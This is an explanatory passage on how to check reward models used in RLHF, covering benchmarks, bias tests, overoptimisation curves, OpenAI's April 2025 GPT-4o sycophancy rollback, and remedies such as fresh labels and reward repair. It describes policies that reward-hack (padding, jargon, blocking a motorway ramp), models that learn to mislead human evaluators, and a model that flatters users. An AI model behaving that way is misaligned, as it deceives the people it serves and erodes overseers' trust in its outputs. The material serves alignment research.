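|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The predictor correctly ranks the good answer above the fair one, but it ranks the poor answer above both. If a developer samples pairs of different answers, only 8% include the poor answer, so the predictor is 92% accurate even though it predicts the highest reward for the worst answer.

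### Accuracy on a small expert-labelled set

The same count is more informative when the labels come from people with the knowledge and time to check each answer. A predictor that agrees well with the crowd but poorly with these experts has probably learned a bias that the crowd shares. A few hundred pairs can reveal only a large gap between the two agreement rates. At 75% agreement, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 200 pairs and just under 3 with 1,000.

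Public benchmarks are a shared version of this check. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. In five of the areas, the predictor must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. The benchmark uses programs, manual checks and agreement between language models to identify correct answers, so it depends less on lay evaluators' taste. Leading predictors scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

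Neither a benchmark nor a private expert set covers answers that nobody thought to include. If the experts label only answers the policy generated before training, they may never see the poor answer in the table above.

### Pairs that differ only in length, tone or format

A developer can test for a particular bias by changing one surface feature of an answer and scoring both versions with the predictor. The change might be to add padding, use bullet points, or replace "probably" with "certainly" where the evidence supports both equally well. If the predictor gives the padded version a higher score in 80 of 100 pairs, it is rewarding length. For a harder test, the developer can put a factual error in the more polished answer. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests predictors on subtle errors and differences in style, and predictors that did better on it also chose better answers to coding and mathematics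 problems.

These tests need hardly any human labels, but they find only the biases someone thought to test for. Testing one feature at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. Oprea and Bâra found that individual features had weak effects but interactions between features influenced what the models learned.

Correcting for a known bias may not be enough either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate predictor. Correcting for length did not stop quality from falling as training continued, and may have made the fall worse.

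### What benchmark scores forecast

Malik and colleagues compared predictors' benchmark scores with their performance in two uses. In one, each of 113 predictors scored 16 finished answers, and the highest-scoring answer was chosen. The quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the predictors' benchmark scores.

In another experiment, Malik and colleagues used each of 17 predictors to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Predictors with low benchmark scores tended to produce poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some top-scoring predictors hardly helped because they had been built from a different model family than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary for good training but does not guarantee it. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring predictor's recipe to their own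 model instead of using the predictor as it is.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top predictors, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that this benchmark is useful overall but stops distinguishing between predictors once most score above 90. The paper also found that a predictor with 7 billion parameters tended to make a policy's answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.

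A specialised benchmark may better forecast the quality of chosen answers, but the evidence is weak. Scores on *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.700 with that quality, compared with 0.633 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that only nine predictors were tested, too few to tell the two correlations apart. The study also measured quality by similarity to a counsellor's reply, a crude measure of good counselling.

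*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the gap between benchmark accuracy and training results. The study looked at predictors that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of them had nearly equal accuracy on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with one kept improving, while the quality of the policy trained with the other collapsed.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
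|---|---|---|
| Correct choices on RewardBench 2 pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Trained policy | Improved | Collapsed |

In an illustration from the paper, a user describes freezing during a presentation. The predictor rightly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because that reply contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on that judgement can learn to write lists instead of sympathetic replies. The comparison involves only two predictors, and a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the predictors' reasons matched them. Still, asking experts to explain a sample of their choices may be worth the extra time, because a verdict alone doesn't show when a predictor is right for the wrong reason.

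Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, regardless of how much harm they do. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes hardly matter, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy is very unlikely to produce. A low score for a mediocre answer can even speed up learning, because the policy might otherwise settle on that answer. Measures that weight mistakes by their likely harm usually predict the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy does, but their correlation with that performance could still be weak.

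### True quality as training proceeds

The most direct check is to judge samples of the policy's output at intervals during training. This can reveal overoptimisation, in which predicted reward keeps rising after true quality starts to fall.

The three answers above are enough to produce it. Suppose the model writes several answers independently and returns the one with the highest predicted reward:

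| Answers to choose from | Average predicted reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Choosing from more answers helps at first because the good answer replaces the fair one. With 100 answers, there is an 87% chance that at least one is the poor answer, which the predictor selects whenever it appears. A developer who watched only the predicted reward would see steady improvement.

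Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" predictor to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller predictors on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller predictors and tracked how the gold predictor scored the results.

They expressed the amount of optimisation as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The gold score followed these curves:

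choosing the best of *n* answers: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the predictor's faults reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score for best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2, or choosing from about 150 answers. The score returns to its starting level at *d* = 4, or about 24 million answers. The researchers fitted the best-of-*n* formula to data for up to 1,000 answers, then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000.

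Larger predictors and more labels both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many labels helped, but training on the same labels four times did not.

These results come from GPT-3-era models and exclude human error by design. The gold predictor's labels were correct by definition, so the curves show the effect of a predictor copying those labels imperfectly, not the effect of errors in the labels.

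A flawed predictor doesn't always produce a rise and fall, either. For example, a predictor whose scores are all off by the same amount still picks the best answer (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). A problem also may not show up in a single quality curve. In the robot experiments in *CriticHack* (2026), task success rose during training while one specific kind of failure became more common.

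### Results with people and with expert stand-ins

If the evaluators who check the policy share the bias of those who trained it, the check can fail too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, training raised human approval by 6 to 9 percentage points on question answering and by 14 on programming, but barely raised correctness. People also accepted more wrong answers than before, so a developer who relied on approval alone would have mistaken the training for a success. Wrong answers from policies trained on the true reward misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the problem.

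An answer key can reveal such a decline quickly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, accuracy on a 320-question test set had fallen by 43 percentage points. The model's answers had become 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

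In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied two tasks without an answer key: writing short stories and planning AI alignment experiments. A strong language model played the expert, and a weaker one served as the predictor. Training against the weaker model at first raised the scores the expert gave, but they began to fall within a few hundred steps. The study shows how a predictor can diverge from a better-informed judge, but because no human experts took part, it does not show how often they would see the same decline.

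### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings come from the same person the answer may be flattering. OpenAI still considers them useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

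Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify flattery, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

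OpenAI does not blame the thumbs signal alone. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer post of 2 May gives an early assessment that several changes, involving user feedback, memory and newer data, had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the problem. OpenAI believes these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much it contributed is unknown.

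The user trial was a poor check on this bias because, like the new reward signal, it mostly measured whether users liked the answers. The testers' vague unease turned out to be better evidence than the detailed test results, so experts' judgements can be valuable even without a breakdown.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It had also promised in its first post to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

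### Fresh labels on the current policy

New labels on the policy's current behavior can correct a predictor where it has become unreliable. The Pong agents that learned endless rallies were trained without such labels.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining. If training covers the same total distance in *k* rounds, with a new predictor for each, the final gold score rises by β × *d* × log(*k*). Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from four to eight. They did not test this estimate, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains.

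In the story-writing task, Ye and Benton found that both the kind of feedback and its freshness mattered. They trained one predictor on the expert's full written assessments and another on only its numerical scores. Both began with 20,000 labelled stories and received 10,000 new ones at each update.

The policy improved as much with the predictor trained on written assessments as it did when the expert scored every story directly. With the score-only predictor, overoptimisation began within 200 steps of every update. The same expert supplied both kinds of feedback, so the difference cannot come from the evaluator's skill. It may arise partly because the first predictor wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. In a comparison with fewer labels, written feedback worked just as well without the expert's scores as with them.

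Using written assessments, the method matched direct expert scoring with a third as many expert labels for stories and a tenth as many for research plans. In related experiments that changed only the predictor's instructions, Ye and Benton found it hard to reverse overoptimisation once it had happened. They checked 100 expert-scored samples every 50 steps and updated the predictor when quality fell. Choosing samples where the predictor was least certain or furthest from the expert's score worked no better than choosing at random. They ran each method only once or twice.

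### Penalties for leaving familiar ground

A cheaper remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point:

training reward = predicted reward − penalty weight × KL divergence

Penalising distance from the starting model keeps the policy closer to behaviour that the labels cover, but it adds no information about which new behaviour is good. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

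How far the policy can safely move from its starting point depends on the labels, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often did not examine this connection. A penalty for moving away works best when the starting policy is already good. If the starting policy is poor, staying close to it prevents improvement as well as exploitation of the predictor.

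### Using preferences to repair a hand-written reward

Sometimes an engineer can write a reward that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep such a reward and learn a correction from comparisons:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + learned correction

In one of their tasks, self-driving cars earn reward for a high average speed on a motorway. They learn to block the on-ramp, which keeps other cars from joining and slowing the traffic. The repair works in a loop:

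1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Compare its attempts with those of a reference policy, such as an older or simpler controller.
3. Fit the correction to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. Repeat with the repaired reward.

Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 points to an attempt that blocks the ramp and 8 to one that lets cars merge, but the evaluator prefers merging. The fit could correct this by raising the merging score or lowering the blocking score. The method favours lowering the blocking score, for example to 6, because hand-written rewards more often overvalue a loophole than undervalue good behaviour. Where the hand-written reward already matches the evaluator's preferences, the method discourages any change.

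Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the repair method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small gardening game. In all four, it matched or beat the alternatives, which included learning a reward from scratch and keeping the policy close to a reference policy. After two updates, it was clearly ahead in every task except traffic control. The reference policy could be poor, because it only had to provide a useful contrast.

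A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with random errors but no shared bias. The results average only three runs. Each comparison covered two whole attempts, which lasted up to 5,760 steps each in the insulin task. A layperson could probably see that cars are blocking a ramp, but judging insulin doses would take a specialist. Training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the insulin policy worse, so a repaired reward needs the same checks during training as a learned one.

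### From symptom to remedy

A symptom such as low agreement with held-out labels can have several causes, including real differences in taste. It is worth having a knowledgeable person examine a few dozen failures before paying for thousands of labels.

| Symptom | Most likely cause | What to buy next |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out labels is low, and evaluators contradict their own earlier answers | Label noise | More labels on new pairs, and repeated labels for the test set |
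| The predictor agrees with the crowd but not with experts | Label bias | Expert-checked labels on the kinds of pairs where they differ |
| Padding or a confident tone raises the score | Label bias | Checked pairs in which the plainer answer is better |
| Evaluators' approval rises but checked correctness does not | Label bias | More time and checking tools for evaluators, or experts |
| The predictor is accurate on old outputs but not on the current policy's | Poor coverage | Fresh labels on current outputs, after returning to an earlier version of the policy |
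| The predictor chooses correctly for the wrong reasons | Too coarse a label | Written reasons or marked errors from experts |
| Overall quality rises while one kind of failure grows | Too coarse a label | A separate label for that failure |
| Almost every attempt fails, and the predictor cannot tell good steps from bad | Too coarse a label | Step labels or a few checkpoints |
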